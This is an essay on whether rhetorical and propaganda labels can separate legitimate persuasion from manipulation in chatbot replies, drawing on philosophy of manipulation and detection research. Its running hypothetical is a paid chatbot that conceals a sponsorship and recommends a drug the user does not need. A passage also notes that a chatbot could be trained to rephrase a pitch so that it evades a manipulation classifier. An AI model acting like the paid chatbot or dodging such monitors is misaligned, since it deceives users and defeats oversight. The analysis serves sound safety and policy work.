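# Can rhetorical labels separate legitimate argument from manipulation in AI outputs?

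## What the labels are and what they would have to do

A rhetorical label is a category that a reader or a computer program assigns to a piece of text based on the kind of appeal it makes, such as an appeal to evidence, authority, fear or popularity. A technique taxonomy is a fixed list of these labels with a definition for each. Teachers of rhetoric made such lists in antiquity, and critics of propaganda made new ones in the twentieth century. Researchers now apply them to AI-written text, including chatbot replies, and some treat particular labels as signs of manipulation. Treating labels this way assumes that the kind of appeal shows whether an argument is legitimate.

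Regulators and developers both need to tell manipulation from legitimate argument. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to undermine informed decisions, and Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, takes the ban as showing the need to distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Developers need the distinction when they test their own models, as Google DeepMind did in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). A blanket rule against persuasion would help neither group. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with language models, found persuasive techniques throughout the replies, most often appeals to logic and evidence. Some of this persuasion is desirable, as when a chatbot explains why chest pain needs a doctor. The concern is a narrower set of methods, such as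 the deception, threats and exploitation of vulnerabilities listed in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025).

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion, deception

"Persuasion" is a broad term. The annotation guide in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) lists advising, educating and manipulating as other names for it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, also uses the term broadly but subdivides it. Much of the field's vocabulary follows the same divisions.

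Rational persuasion is influence through reasons and evidence that the person can assess. Jones and Bergen add that the person must be able to see how the influence works. Coercion leaves the person no reasonable alternative, usually because the consequences of refusing would be too severe. Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Deception means inducing a false belief. Jones and Bergen count it as a type of manipulation. For AI systems, they drop the usual requirement that the deceiver intend to deceive, because it is disputed whether language models have intentions.

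The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) recounts a medical case from the 1980s that places manipulation between persuasion and force. A doctor could convince a patient to take a necessary drug, or force the patient to take it. The doctor could also make it clear that a refusal would be upsetting, and the patient, still unconvinced, might give in to stay on good terms. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who devised the case, called that manipulation, although the doctor has told no lie and the drug is the right one.

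Ordinary speakers may not sort influence the way researchers do. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues listed 42 influence techniques and collected the views of 164 people in the UK. The participants saw persuasive techniques as covert and fairly harmless, and manipulative or coercive ones as overt and harmful, though some techniques fitted both categories. Jones and Bergen take nearly the opposite view, defining manipulation as covert.

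### One sentence, two chatbots

Suppose a chatbot tells a user: "Most cardiologists would advise this drug, and people who skip it have more heart attacks."

In the honest case, the sentence is accurate and relevant to this user, who has the condition the drug treats. In the sales case, a drug company pays for the recommendation and the chatbot has data showing that this user would not benefit, but it mentions neither fact. Both halves of its sentence can still be true. Most cardiologists may well advise the drug for most patients, and people who skip it may well have more heart attacks on average, but the user has no way of knowing that they are an exception.

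Most people would call the honest case good advice and the sales case manipulation. But the words are identical, so any label that depends only on the words must be the same in both cases. A test for manipulation based on that label would either wrongly flag the honest chatbot or fail to flag the paid one.

### From Aristotle to the annotators

The oldest influential scheme has only three categories. In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines rhetoric as the ability to see what could persuade in a given case. He says a speech can persuade through the speaker's character (*ethos*), the audience's emotions (*pathos*) or the argument itself (*logos*). By character, he means the credibility speakers earn through what they say in the speech. A modern "appeal to authority" is a little different because it usually relies on someone else's credibility, as the chatbot's appeal to cardiologists does.

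None of the three appeals is illegitimate in itself. Aristotle does complain about handbooks that teach little except how to stir up prejudice, pity and anger, and he compares working on a judge in this way to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He objects largely because such appeals have nothing to do with the facts of the case. Scholars still argue over how much this restricts the permissible means of persuasion. *Aristotle’s Rhetoric* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is clearer about the ends. It reads him as holding that the art is neutral between just and unjust causes, and that people can misuse it as they can misuse wealth. Aristotle defines a sophist by moral purpose rather than skill. Identifying which appeals a speech uses therefore shows how it persuades, but isn't enough to judge it morally.

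The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American educational body, had a more defensive aim. It wanted citizens to notice when somebody was working on them. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) set out seven devices:

- name calling, which attaches a bad name to a person or idea so that the audience rejects it without looking at the evidence
- glittering generalities, which do the opposite with "virtue words" such as freedom or honor
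- transfer, which carries over the prestige of something revered, such as a church or a flag
- testimonial, an endorsement of anything from a cigarette to a national policy
- plain folks, in which a politician or businessman poses as an ordinary person
- card-stacking, which covers omission, distortion, false emphasis and outright lies
- band wagon, the claim that everybody is doing it.

*Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) traces the unsigned article to Clyde R. Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College. Within a few years, an estimated one million schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach. Users of modern taxonomies will recognize the complaints Sproule collects. The categories overlapped, which made them useless for counting. Experimenters found that learning the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing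 people's attitudes. Critics also charged that the devices made people suspicious of everything and did not separate good propaganda from bad, an objection that gained force once liberals wanted to rally the country against Hitler.

The Institute largely agreed with its critics on that last point. It repeatedly told readers to judge separately whether a piece of propaganda served a useful or harmful end. It objected to propagandists using people's emotions without their knowledge, even for a good end, but it did not condemn emotion itself. This moral criterion concerns what the audience knows, so a reader cannot apply it just by spotting a flag or a testimonial.

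Today's taxonomies descend in part from Miller's list. Their makers want labels that annotators can apply to thousands of passages and that software can then learn. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) compiled eighteen techniques from earlier inventories, which ranged from Miller's seven to the 69 on Wikipedia. Lists have multiplied since. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues use 25 techniques in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), and *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) uses 48 strategies. The playbook paper compared its strategies with the 23 techniques in an earlier version of the Piskorski list. Thirteen of the 23 had a direct counterpart, seven had a partial one and three had none. The labels have also reached the public through a tool, described in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for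 Multimodal Content Verification* (2026), that highlights sentences in which a classifier has detected one of 23 techniques.

Purpose and knowledge matter a great deal, but the labels go by wording. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), the report on a competition between detection systems, explains that intent is hard to prove, whereas anyone can analyse the language. This is sensible engineering, but it excludes some techniques. The 2019 list admitted only those that an annotator could judge from the text without consulting other sources, so it left out card-stacking. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a later competition with fourteen techniques, left it out again. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis had already called card-stacking the hardest device to detect, partly because readers lack the information they would need. It is also the device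 that best fits the sales case, where the chatbot says true things and omits the fact that matters.

### Descriptive and evaluative labels

Technique taxonomies mix two sorts of label that place very different demands on the person applying them.

A descriptive label, such as "cites an authority", can be applied without judging whether the argument is good. Piskorski and colleagues define appeal to authority in a similar way. Their label covers both valid and invalid authorities, and they note that citing a valid one is not a fallacy. The definition of an evaluative label includes a fault in the passage. A passage is a straw man only if it misrepresents what the opponent said, and a false dilemma only if more than two options exist. It is an exaggeration only if the thing is smaller, or less good or bad, than described.

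The two kinds of label differ in whether a reader who knows the language perfectly but nothing about the subject could apply them. That reader can see that the chatbot has invoked cardiologists, but can't tell whether "either you take this drug or you accept a high risk of a heart attack" is a false dilemma, because that depends on what other treatments exist. Evaluative labels come closer to what a critic of manipulation cares about, but applying them requires facts from outside the text. Even then, the fault may be an honest mistake, since a confused person can set up a false dilemma and believe it.

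Small differences in definition can move a sentence in or out of a category. Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, restrict appeal to authority to claims that rest on an expert's word with no other supporting evidence. The chatbot also mentions heart attacks, so its sentence arguably falls outside this definition. It probably still fits the definition that Piskorski and colleagues use, which covers text that relies on the authority's weight.

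A taxonomy can also attach a verdict to a largely descriptive label in advance. *SafePersuasion* (Kong, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts ten techniques into four kinds of rational persuasion and six kinds of manipulation. It classes empirical evidence as rational and authority appeal as manipulative, on the ground that authority appeal exploits a mental shortcut. One half of the cardiologist sentence therefore counts as rational persuasion and the other as manipulation, whether or not anyone is paying the chatbot.

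### Three requirements

For a label to separate legitimate argument from manipulation in practice, it would have to meet three requirements.

A label needs validity, meaning that it picks out what people use it to detect, in this case manipulation. The cardiologist example shows that wording alone cannot do this perfectly, but a label could still be a useful statistical clue if manipulators favoured certain appeals. How useful it is depends on how rare manipulation is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 chatbot replies are manipulative, and that an appeal to fear appears in 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. The label would then flag 30 manipulative replies and 190 legitimate ones. Although appeals to fear are three times as common among the manipulative replies, only about one flagged reply in seven is manipulative.

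A label also needs to be reliable, meaning that different people, or the same person on two occasions, should give the same text the same label. Researchers measure this as inter-annotator agreement, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance. A highly reliable label can still have no validity. Annotators would agree almost perfectly on whether a reply mentions a doctor, but would learn nothing about manipulation from it. Low reliability, however, limits validity. If two annotators answer a yes-or-no question about 100 texts and disagree on 20, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10 percent. "Hides a payment that the user would want to know about" would be an excellent label for the sales case, but annotators who see only the conversation could only guess whether it applies.

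The last requirement, robustness, applies to the automatic classifiers used to label text at scale. A robust classifier stays accurate when the wording changes but the meaning does not. "Ask heart specialists and most will recommend this drug; patients who go without it suffer more heart attacks" ought to get the same labels as the original sentence. Agreement among human annotators does not guarantee robustness, because a classifier may rely on different features of the text than they did. Dimitrov and colleagues describe an early propaganda detector trained on articles that were labelled according to the outlet that published them. It did well on outlets from its training data and much worse on new ones. Later experiments confirmed that a model trained this way can learn to recognise the publisher instead of the propaganda.

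A classifier could pass that test and still be no use against manipulation. One that found every appeal to authority, however phrased, would always give the honest chatbot and the paid one the same label. Fragile classifiers have a different problem, because AI systems can easily rephrase a message. A developer who trained a chatbot to avoid a classifier's flags might get one that makes the same sales pitch in words the classifier does not recognise.

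## What makes influence manipulative

The honest chatbot and the paid one use the same words, so something other than the words must make one of them manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what that is. They usually test a definition by looking for clear manipulation that it excludes or innocent influence that it includes, and every definition so far has had trouble with one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, revised in March 2026, surveys most of the proposed definitions. It starts from ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, charm and emotional blackmail.

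### Bypassing reason

Many philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's capacity to reason. Subliminal advertising would clearly fit this definition if it worked as people imagine, because a message too brief to notice would change what someone bought without giving them anything to think about. But a definition this strict excludes nearly all ordinary manipulation. The target of a guilt trip, for example, still deliberates and treats guilt as one more thing to weigh.

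A looser definition, which counts any influence that doesn't work through reasons as manipulation, covers too much. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the examples of dressing well for a job interview and smiling at a clerk. People do these things hoping to influence somebody without offering a reason, but hardly anyone would call them manipulative. Tone of voice works in the same way. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, and listeners can tell which from the delivery. If that counts as bypassing reason, all speech is manipulative. Some emotional appeals are also appropriate, so the definition would need a way to separate those from the rest, which is close to the original problem.

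The other half of the definition, about subverting reason, also has a counterexample. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) imagines a man named Jacques who believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments for atheism and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James has clearly manipulated him, yet Jacques reasoned as he should have, given what he believed.

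### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. One of Gorin's medical cases fits this definition well. A 90-year-old patient insists on a treatment that her doctor considers futile. The doctor truthfully tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 percent do, and she decides that it is too risky. She understands the statistic but doesn't know that the way the doctor framed it changed her mind.

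Nagging and guilt trips do not fit the view that manipulation must be hidden. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, observes that people are often well aware of such tactics, which can work anyway. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That is true of Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who poses as Othello's friend while plotting his ruin, but not of a teenager nagging for a new phone, whose parents know exactly what the teenager wants.

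Concealment may not be enough for manipulation either. Todd's encyclopedia entry *Manipulation* (2013) adapts an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road lies to travellers who ask for Pinsk and sends them to Minsk. Todd doubts that this is manipulation, because the trick requires no special knowledge of the travellers. Cohen also thinks that a simple lie can fall short of manipulation, whereas Jones and Bergen count all deception as manipulation. So one could argue that the chatbot in the sales case only deceives its user, though the distinction would not help the user.

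### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares the mind to a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this view, acting manipulatively means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. Claudia Mills gives a narrower account, in which manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Anne Barnhill gives another, in which manipulation makes people fall short of these ideals in ways that are typically not in their own interest.

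Iago is the standard example of a manipulator. He insinuates that Othello's wife is unfaithful, makes a misplaced handkerchief look like evidence, and then exploits Othello's jealousy. Noggle also counts deliberate omissions as manipulation, as when a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes to overhead. The chatbot in the sales case does something similar.

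A strength of this account is that it allows for innocent appeals to emotion. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, is moving the lever the right way. A speaker could also use the same description to distract the listener from something more relevant. Noggle therefore concluded in 1996 that no list of inherently manipulative influences could work, because whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the speaker means to move the listener.

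Pressure is the main difficulty. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of a husband who cooks horribly and tells his wife to eat his food or he will hurt himself. The threat may be real and her alarm justified, so she need not have acquired a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

### Bad in fact, or only in the influencer's eyes?

A definition of manipulation based on faulty beliefs or bad reasons needs a standard for what counts as faulty. That standard could be the facts, the target's view or the influencer's view. In a 1996 paper, Noggle favours the influencer's view. Lying works this way, since a person who says something they believe to be false has lied even if it turns out to be true. Noggle adds that a rule against manipulation would be of little use if people could not tell when they were breaking it, and people do know what they are trying to do.

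A drawback of Noggle's account is that it implies sincere people never manipulate. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not acting manipulatively, but insists that this may be worse than manipulation. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, and Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage of the term is inconsistent.

Suppose a pharmacist recommends the heart drug in the chatbot's exact words, sincerely but wrongly believing that it will help this customer. In Noggle's view, this is an honest mistake. Under a purely objective standard, the pharmacist has given a bad reason and could count as a manipulator, which seems harsh. Now suppose a swindler recommends a drug they think is useless, and it happens to help. The swindler is a manipulator by Noggle's standard but might not be by the objective one. Noggle's standard seems better for assigning blame, but the objective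 standard is more useful for protecting patients, because bad advice harms people whether or not the adviser intends harm.

The choice also affects what an outsider would have to find out. A doctor with the customer's records could check whether the advice was in fact bad. Noggle's standard is harder to apply. To know whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, an observer would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones is and ought to be, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle thinks this is so difficult that a society wanting less manipulation should encourage people to examine their own intentions rather than punish one another.

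### Pressure

Faden, Beauchamp and King base their account on pressure. In their example, a doctor lets a patient see that a refusal would be upsetting. The doctor does not need to trick the patient, because the patient finds it awkward to say no. This pressure is not coercion, since the patient could still refuse. Nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail all fit the account easily.

Defining manipulation as pressure leaves out Iago, who gets his way without making Othello worse off for refusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation. Some of them define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers more cases than either half does alone, but it does not explain why two such different things should both be called manipulation.

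### Failing to track reasons

Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. An honest adviser's advice depends on what the other person has reason to do, and would change if those reasons changed, while a manipulator's advice does not depend on them in the right way. In Massimo Renzo's related account, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and use people's own powers of reasoning to do it.

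Gorin thinks that even good advice can be manipulative. In one example, a schemer plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months' time, and until then tries to win their trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and claims that are easy to check. The schemer then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin still counts the two months of advice as manipulation, because the schemer offered good reasons only for the effect they would have.

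In Cohen's presentation, Gorin's full definition applies to anyone who deliberately influences another person without coercion and meets one of four conditions:

- The influencer believes that the person lacks sufficient reason to do the thing.
- The influencer believes that the person has sufficient reason, but has some other motive for influencing them.
- The person's reason does motivate the influencer, who nevertheless gets them to act on a different one.
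- The influencer uses a method that does not reliably track reasons, such as background music.

The second condition is broad. Suppose the drug in the sales case would in fact help the user, but the chatbot recommends it only because of the payment. Under Gorin's definition, this is manipulation. Under Noggle's 1996 account, it probably isn't, since nothing is leading the user astray, unless the user ought to consider the payment itself.

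Cohen objects that people can apply Gorin's definition only if they already have a sense of what manipulation is. In one example, David wants to meet Dina's friend, who may come to a party if Dina does. In the first version, Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that she would make excellent professional contacts there. In the second, David approaches her with the same advice, knowing that she is attracted to him. Cohen finds manipulation only in the second version, although David's advice and ulterior motive are the same in both. None of Gorin's conditions concerns who started the conversation or how Dina feels about David.

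### Disregard for reasons

Klenk thinks philosophers should pay less attention to what manipulators intend and more to what they neglect. In Klenk's account, manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Influence is manipulative if it fails either of two tests. The first is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the person. The second is whether the chosen method would in fact have revealed them. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, in which the speaker doesn't care whether what they say is true.

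A politician in one of Klenk's examples cares nothing for the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because the voters do care. The arguments are sound and the voters are right to accept them, so an account of manipulation as trickery has difficulty explaining what is wrong. Klenk's account explains it easily, and also covers people who sulk to get their way without ever forming a plan. Yet on this account, someone who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a medicine isn't manipulating anyone, even if they have no interest in the lives of the people who read it.

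Klenk's account counts many lovers and parents as manipulators. He accepts this and adds that such manipulation is often harmless. One of Cohen's cases against Gorin may be a stronger counterexample. Michael advises Rachel to take a master's degree because it is the best thing for her. He plans to take one too, but he hides his enthusiasm because Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does. Cohen calls this manipulation, but Michael appears to pass both of Klenk's tests, since he chose a flat delivery so that Rachel would respond to the reasons.

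### Mistakes and clusters

In the book *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle tries to explain both trickery and pressure with a single theory. This "Mistake Account" defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure induces a weak-willed choice, in which the person acts against their own better judgement. For example, a parent might give in to pressure and buy an ice cream just to stop a child's nagging, knowing that it is a bad idea.

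It is less clear that pressure always works this way. The patient who takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor may have sensibly decided that the relationship is worth it. Cohen's example of a shrewd beggar raises a similar doubt. The beggar waits until a father is buying expensive chocolates in front of his children, then asks for money. The father wants to set his children an example, and he gives, as his own values recommend. The beggar has skilfully manipulated him, but it is hard to say what mistake the father has made. Cohen directed this case at Noggle's earlier view, but it seems to work against the newer one too.

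In *Manipulation*, a later chapter of the same book, Cohen (2025) gives up on finding a definition after so many have failed. Cohen instead treats manipulation as a cluster concept, one that people apply based on several features, none of which is essential. Its ten criteria include the kind and strength of the intention, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, lack of transparency, the effect on the target, whether the influencer acts for their own sake, and whether people in that situation would expect to be influenced. The more of these criteria a case meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation, and there is no sharp boundary.

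The sales case has most of the features on this list. The chatbot conceals the payment, serves the company's interests and leaves the user worse off, in a conversation where people expect medical information rather than a sales pitch. It relies less on the user's psychology. Cohen's approach handles mixed cases like this better than any definition does, but it gives much less guidance on borderline ones. Cohen also counts much harmless social behaviour as manipulation, such as easing someone's insecurities to help a conversation along, and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, so a developer who adopted this view would still have to decide which manipulation to prevent. It may be more practical to follow Barnhill's advice and identify the particular feature of an influence that worries people, then ask whether influence with that feature is a problem.

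### What a reader could find in the text

These accounts make different facts decisive, and few of those facts are reliably on the page.

| Account | Facts that decide the case | Could a reader find them in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | The effect on the person's thinking | No. A vivid image is visible, but whether the person deliberated is not. |
| Hidden influence | The audience's awareness, and how easily they could become aware | Partly. A disclosure is visible, but a missing one is noticeable only to someone who knows there was something to disclose. |
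| Trickery | Truth, relevance and the fit of the emotion; in Noggle's 1996 version, the influencer's aim and beliefs about these | Sometimes. An expert can spot a false claim, but not what the speaker believed. |
| Pressure | The cost of refusing, and how heavily it weighs on this person | Often, if the speaker puts a threat or reproach into words. Its weight depends on the person. |
| Failing to track reasons | The influencer's motive and beliefs about the person's reasons | Rarely. Good and bad motives can produce the same advice. |
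| Disregard | Why the influencer chose the method, and whether it reveals reasons | Only the second part, and not always. |
| Mistake Account | Whether the influence works by causing a mistake | Sometimes, if the mistake concerns a fact that the reader can check. |
| Cluster concept | Ten criteria, including aim, transparency and effect | Some of them. Flattery is visible, for example, and a hidden beneficiary is not. |

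Rhetorical labels work best if manipulation is a form of pressure, because pressure often has to be expressed to the target in words. But the accounts that best explain the sales case depend on facts about the payment, the chatbot's data and the user's health.

### What an AI system's aim could be

Several of these accounts refer to the influencer's aim, beliefs or lack of concern, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase purchases. The algorithm could easily end up using influences that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them.

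One response is that manipulation doesn't require intention. Another is that it does, so an algorithm without intentions cannot manipulate. According to the Encyclopedia, many people will probably dislike both responses. Pepp and colleagues suggest that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, and Nyholm writes about "manipulation-like" influence.

Human examples suggest that manipulation does not require a deliberate plan. Marcia Baron argues that aiming to get one's way and being reckless about how is enough. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her too little attention. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan seems manipulative even though she does not consciously intend to cause guilt.

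A chatbot can have an "aim" without having an inner purpose. The aim could be the operator's instruction to promote a drug, a result the developer rewarded during training, such as completed sales, or a pattern in the chatbot's behaviour. If the chatbot recommends whichever drug carries a payment, and changes its recommendation when the payment moves to another drug, then selling the drug that carries the payment is its aim in a sense that matters to the user.

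"Disregard" could mean that nothing in a chatbot's training or instructions favours replies that help users see their reasons. Klenk's first test suits machines quite well, because it concerns what the influencer would have done in other circumstances. A developer can rerun a chatbot with the circumstances changed, which nobody can do with a person. The Encyclopedia also mentions the possibility that the fault lies with a designer who took too little care to prevent manipulation.

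This reading may be too broad. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot purely to give answers that users like, and it gives clear explanations only because users often like them. Applied strictly, Klenk's first test would classify even a clear and accurate explanation as manipulative. One could accept this and call such manipulation harmless, as Klenk does for lovers and parents. But then a regulator would learn little from a finding that a chatbot is manipulative.

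Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, avoids the puzzle about machine minds by asking what it takes to be manipulated. Klenk argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, such as denying someone a truth they were entitled to. The way Othello came to suspect his wife would be just as wrong if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. Identifying manipulation therefore means looking at how the behaviour came about, because people can do the same things, such as fall in love or buy a television, with or without being manipulated.

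### The identical-text argument

The cardiologist example can now be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. A rule that sees only the words gives the same words the same verdict every time.
2. The same words can occur in two different situations.
3. In one of those situations the speaker is manipulating someone, and in the other the speaker is not.

It follows that any such rule gets at least one of the two situations wrong.

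The first premise is true of a checklist, an annotator who has only the text, and the largest neural network. A rule that flagged the sentence at random would be an exception, but it would be right about both chatbots only by luck. The second premise is hard to deny for a single sentence, as the two chatbots show.

Most of the accounts of manipulation support the third premise, provided that a chatbot can have an aim or show disregard in one of the senses above. In the sales case, the user cannot easily discover the payment, comes away with a mistaken view of the drug, and follows advice that does not depend on what would be good for them. None of this is true in the honest case. On Cohen's account, the two cases would differ only in degree, but the difference would be large.

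Someone who defined manipulation only as bypassing reason, or only as pressure, could reject the third premise for this pair of chatbots, because the user deliberates in both cases and faces no pressure in either. They would still have to deal with other pairs. For example, a casual user might think nothing of a companion chatbot saying "I'll miss you if you go," but the same words could put real pressure on a lonely user who depends on it. For someone who thinks the paid chatbot merely deceives its user, the argument works just as well with "deceptive" in place of "manipulative".

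The argument rules out a text-only rule that is always right. The error rate of the best such rule depends on how often the sentence is used manipulatively. Suppose that chatbots use the cardiologist sentence 1,000 times and that 300 of those uses are manipulative. A rule that always flags the sentence wrongly flags 700 honest replies, while a rule that never flags it misses 300 manipulative ones. Never flagging it is therefore the best text-only rule, even though it is wrong in 30 percent of cases and catches no manipulation. Flagging at random would produce more errors, with an average of 500 if half the uses were flagged.

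With these numbers, it may still make sense to flag the sentence if missing a manipulative reply is more than 2.3 times as bad as accusing an honest one. The rule would then catch all the manipulation, but 70 percent of its accusations would be false.

Labels do no better than exact wording and often do worse, because they group different wordings together. Imagine a second sentence, "Top doctors take this themselves but won't tell their patients," which chatbots use 250 times, 225 of them manipulatively. A rule based on exact wording can pass the first sentence and flag the second. It then misses 300 manipulative replies and wrongly flags 25 others, an error rate of 26 percent across the 1,250 replies. A rule based only on the label "appeal to authority" has to treat both sentences alike. It makes the fewest errors by passing every reply, which misses 525 manipulative ones, an error rate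 of 42 percent.

### Is it enough to be right most of the time?

The identical-text argument doesn't show that a fallible warning is useless. Spam filters make mistakes and are still worth having. A filter that flagged the second sentence above, for example, would do more good than harm, because nine out of ten uses of that sentence are manipulative.

The figure of nine in ten describes how manipulators write now, and they can change their wording. Suppose a filter starts to flag the second sentence, and the 225 manipulative replies that used it switch to the first. The first sentence now has 525 manipulative uses out of 1,225, and the second has only its 25 honest ones. The best text-only rule passes both and gets 42 percent of the replies wrong, no better than the label did. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the manipulative replies now use exactly the same words as the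 honest ones. Labels are therefore more useful against manipulators who don't know about the filter or who cannot do without the suspicious wording. Emotional blackmail, for example, is hard to carry out without conveying some sort of threat.

A second reply is that a sentence is an unfairly small sample, because a full transcript contains much of the context. It shows whether the user asked for advice or the chatbot volunteered it, which is one of the two differences in Cohen's party example. It may show that the user mentioned being lonely or frightened just before the chatbot became more insistent. If the user supplied test results, a doctor reading the transcript could see that the drug was a poor choice. If the user asked whether anyone was paying for the recommendation and the chatbot said no, an investigator would have a specific claim to check.

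This reply is partly right. The more of a conversation a rule takes into account, the harder it is to find an honest conversation that matches a manipulative one word for word. But a rule that only labels the kind of appeal in each passage leaves out much of the evidence in the rest of the conversation. It applies the label "appeal to authority" whether the user begged for advice or never asked for it. A reader who used the whole transcript would rely mainly on the user's circumstances and the order of events, and the label would be a small part of the evidence at most.

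Even a full transcript can also lack some of the facts that decide whether influence is manipulative. If the user never asks about payment and never supplies test results, the honest chatbot and the paid one can hold the same conversation. Gorin's schemer made true statements and gave good advice for two months, and a complete record of them would look like the work of a considerate friend. In Gorin's example, the victim might discover the scheme a year later by reading the schemer's journal.

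## When appeals to authority, emotion and popularity are good arguments

Labels can also make people suspicious of arguments that deserve to persuade them. Everyone sometimes needs to rely on appeals to authority, fear or popularity, or on attacks on a speaker's character. Patients accept a doctor's diagnosis, hikers turn back because a slope frightens them, and jurors are wary of a witness who is the defendant's brother. Yet all four kinds of argument appear on lists of propaganda techniques, and textbooks class them as fallacies, meaning arguments that seem convincing but are faulty.

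Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci argue in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (2015) that almost every supposed fallacy closely resembles some reasonable arguments. This creates a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. A strict definition of a fallacy covers only arguments whose conclusion is claimed to follow with certainty, and hardly anyone makes that claim. A looser definition covers arguments that people do make, but many of those are reasonable.

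One of their examples compares two arguments from missing evidence. A sceptic doubts the memories of satanic cults that some people "recovered" in therapy, because nobody has ever found a physical trace of the cults. A creationist doubts evolution because of gaps in the fossil record. The arguments have the same form but differ in how likely the missing evidence would be to turn up if the doubted claim were true. Cults that killed babies would have left bodies or missing children, whereas fossils form only in rare conditions.

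The label "argument from ignorance" fits both strong and weak arguments, because it doesn't distinguish a search that would probably have found evidence for a true claim from one that probably wouldn't. Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then a search finds no evidence for it. Suppose also that the search would never find evidence for a false claim. If it would have found evidence for a true claim 95 percent of the time, the probability that the claim is true falls from 50 to about 5 percent. If it would have done so only 5 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 49 percent.

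### Testing an appeal to authority

The philosopher Douglas Walton developed a way of assessing such arguments without condemning them in advance. He describes each common type of argument with an argumentation scheme, a template of premises and conclusion that comes with a set of critical questions. An argument that fits the template is presumptive. It is reasonable to accept its conclusion for now, but an unanswered question or new information can defeat it. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives this scheme for expert opinion:

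- Major premise: source E is an expert in the subject that claim A belongs to.
- Minor premise: E asserts A.
- Conclusion: A is true.

The conclusion sounds more certain than Walton intends. In his 1989 version it was only that A "may plausibly be taken to be true", and he still thinks that treating an expert's word as beyond question is fallacious. Six questions test the argument:

- Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
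- Field: is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
- Opinion: what did E say that implies A?
- Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
- Consistency: does A agree with what other experts say?
- Backup evidence: does E have evidence for the claim?

There are also sub-questions, such as whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious. Asking a critical question suspends the argument until there is a good answer, and each good answer strengthens the argument.

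When the chatbot tells a user that most cardiologists would advise a heart drug, its claim passes the field question. The expertise question is harder to answer because the chatbot names no cardiologist. Walton considers unnamed experts one of the most common faults in everyday appeals to expertise, but the honest chatbot and the paid one both have this fault. The opinion and evidence questions do distinguish the two. In the paid chatbot's case, what cardiologists advise for most patients does not imply that this user should take the drug, and the chatbot has data showing that the user would not benefit.

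The payment also matters, although it does not quite fit Walton's list. His trustworthiness question is about the expert, and the cardiologists may be trustworthy. Because the chatbot is relaying their views, the user also needs to ask whether the chatbot is reliable.

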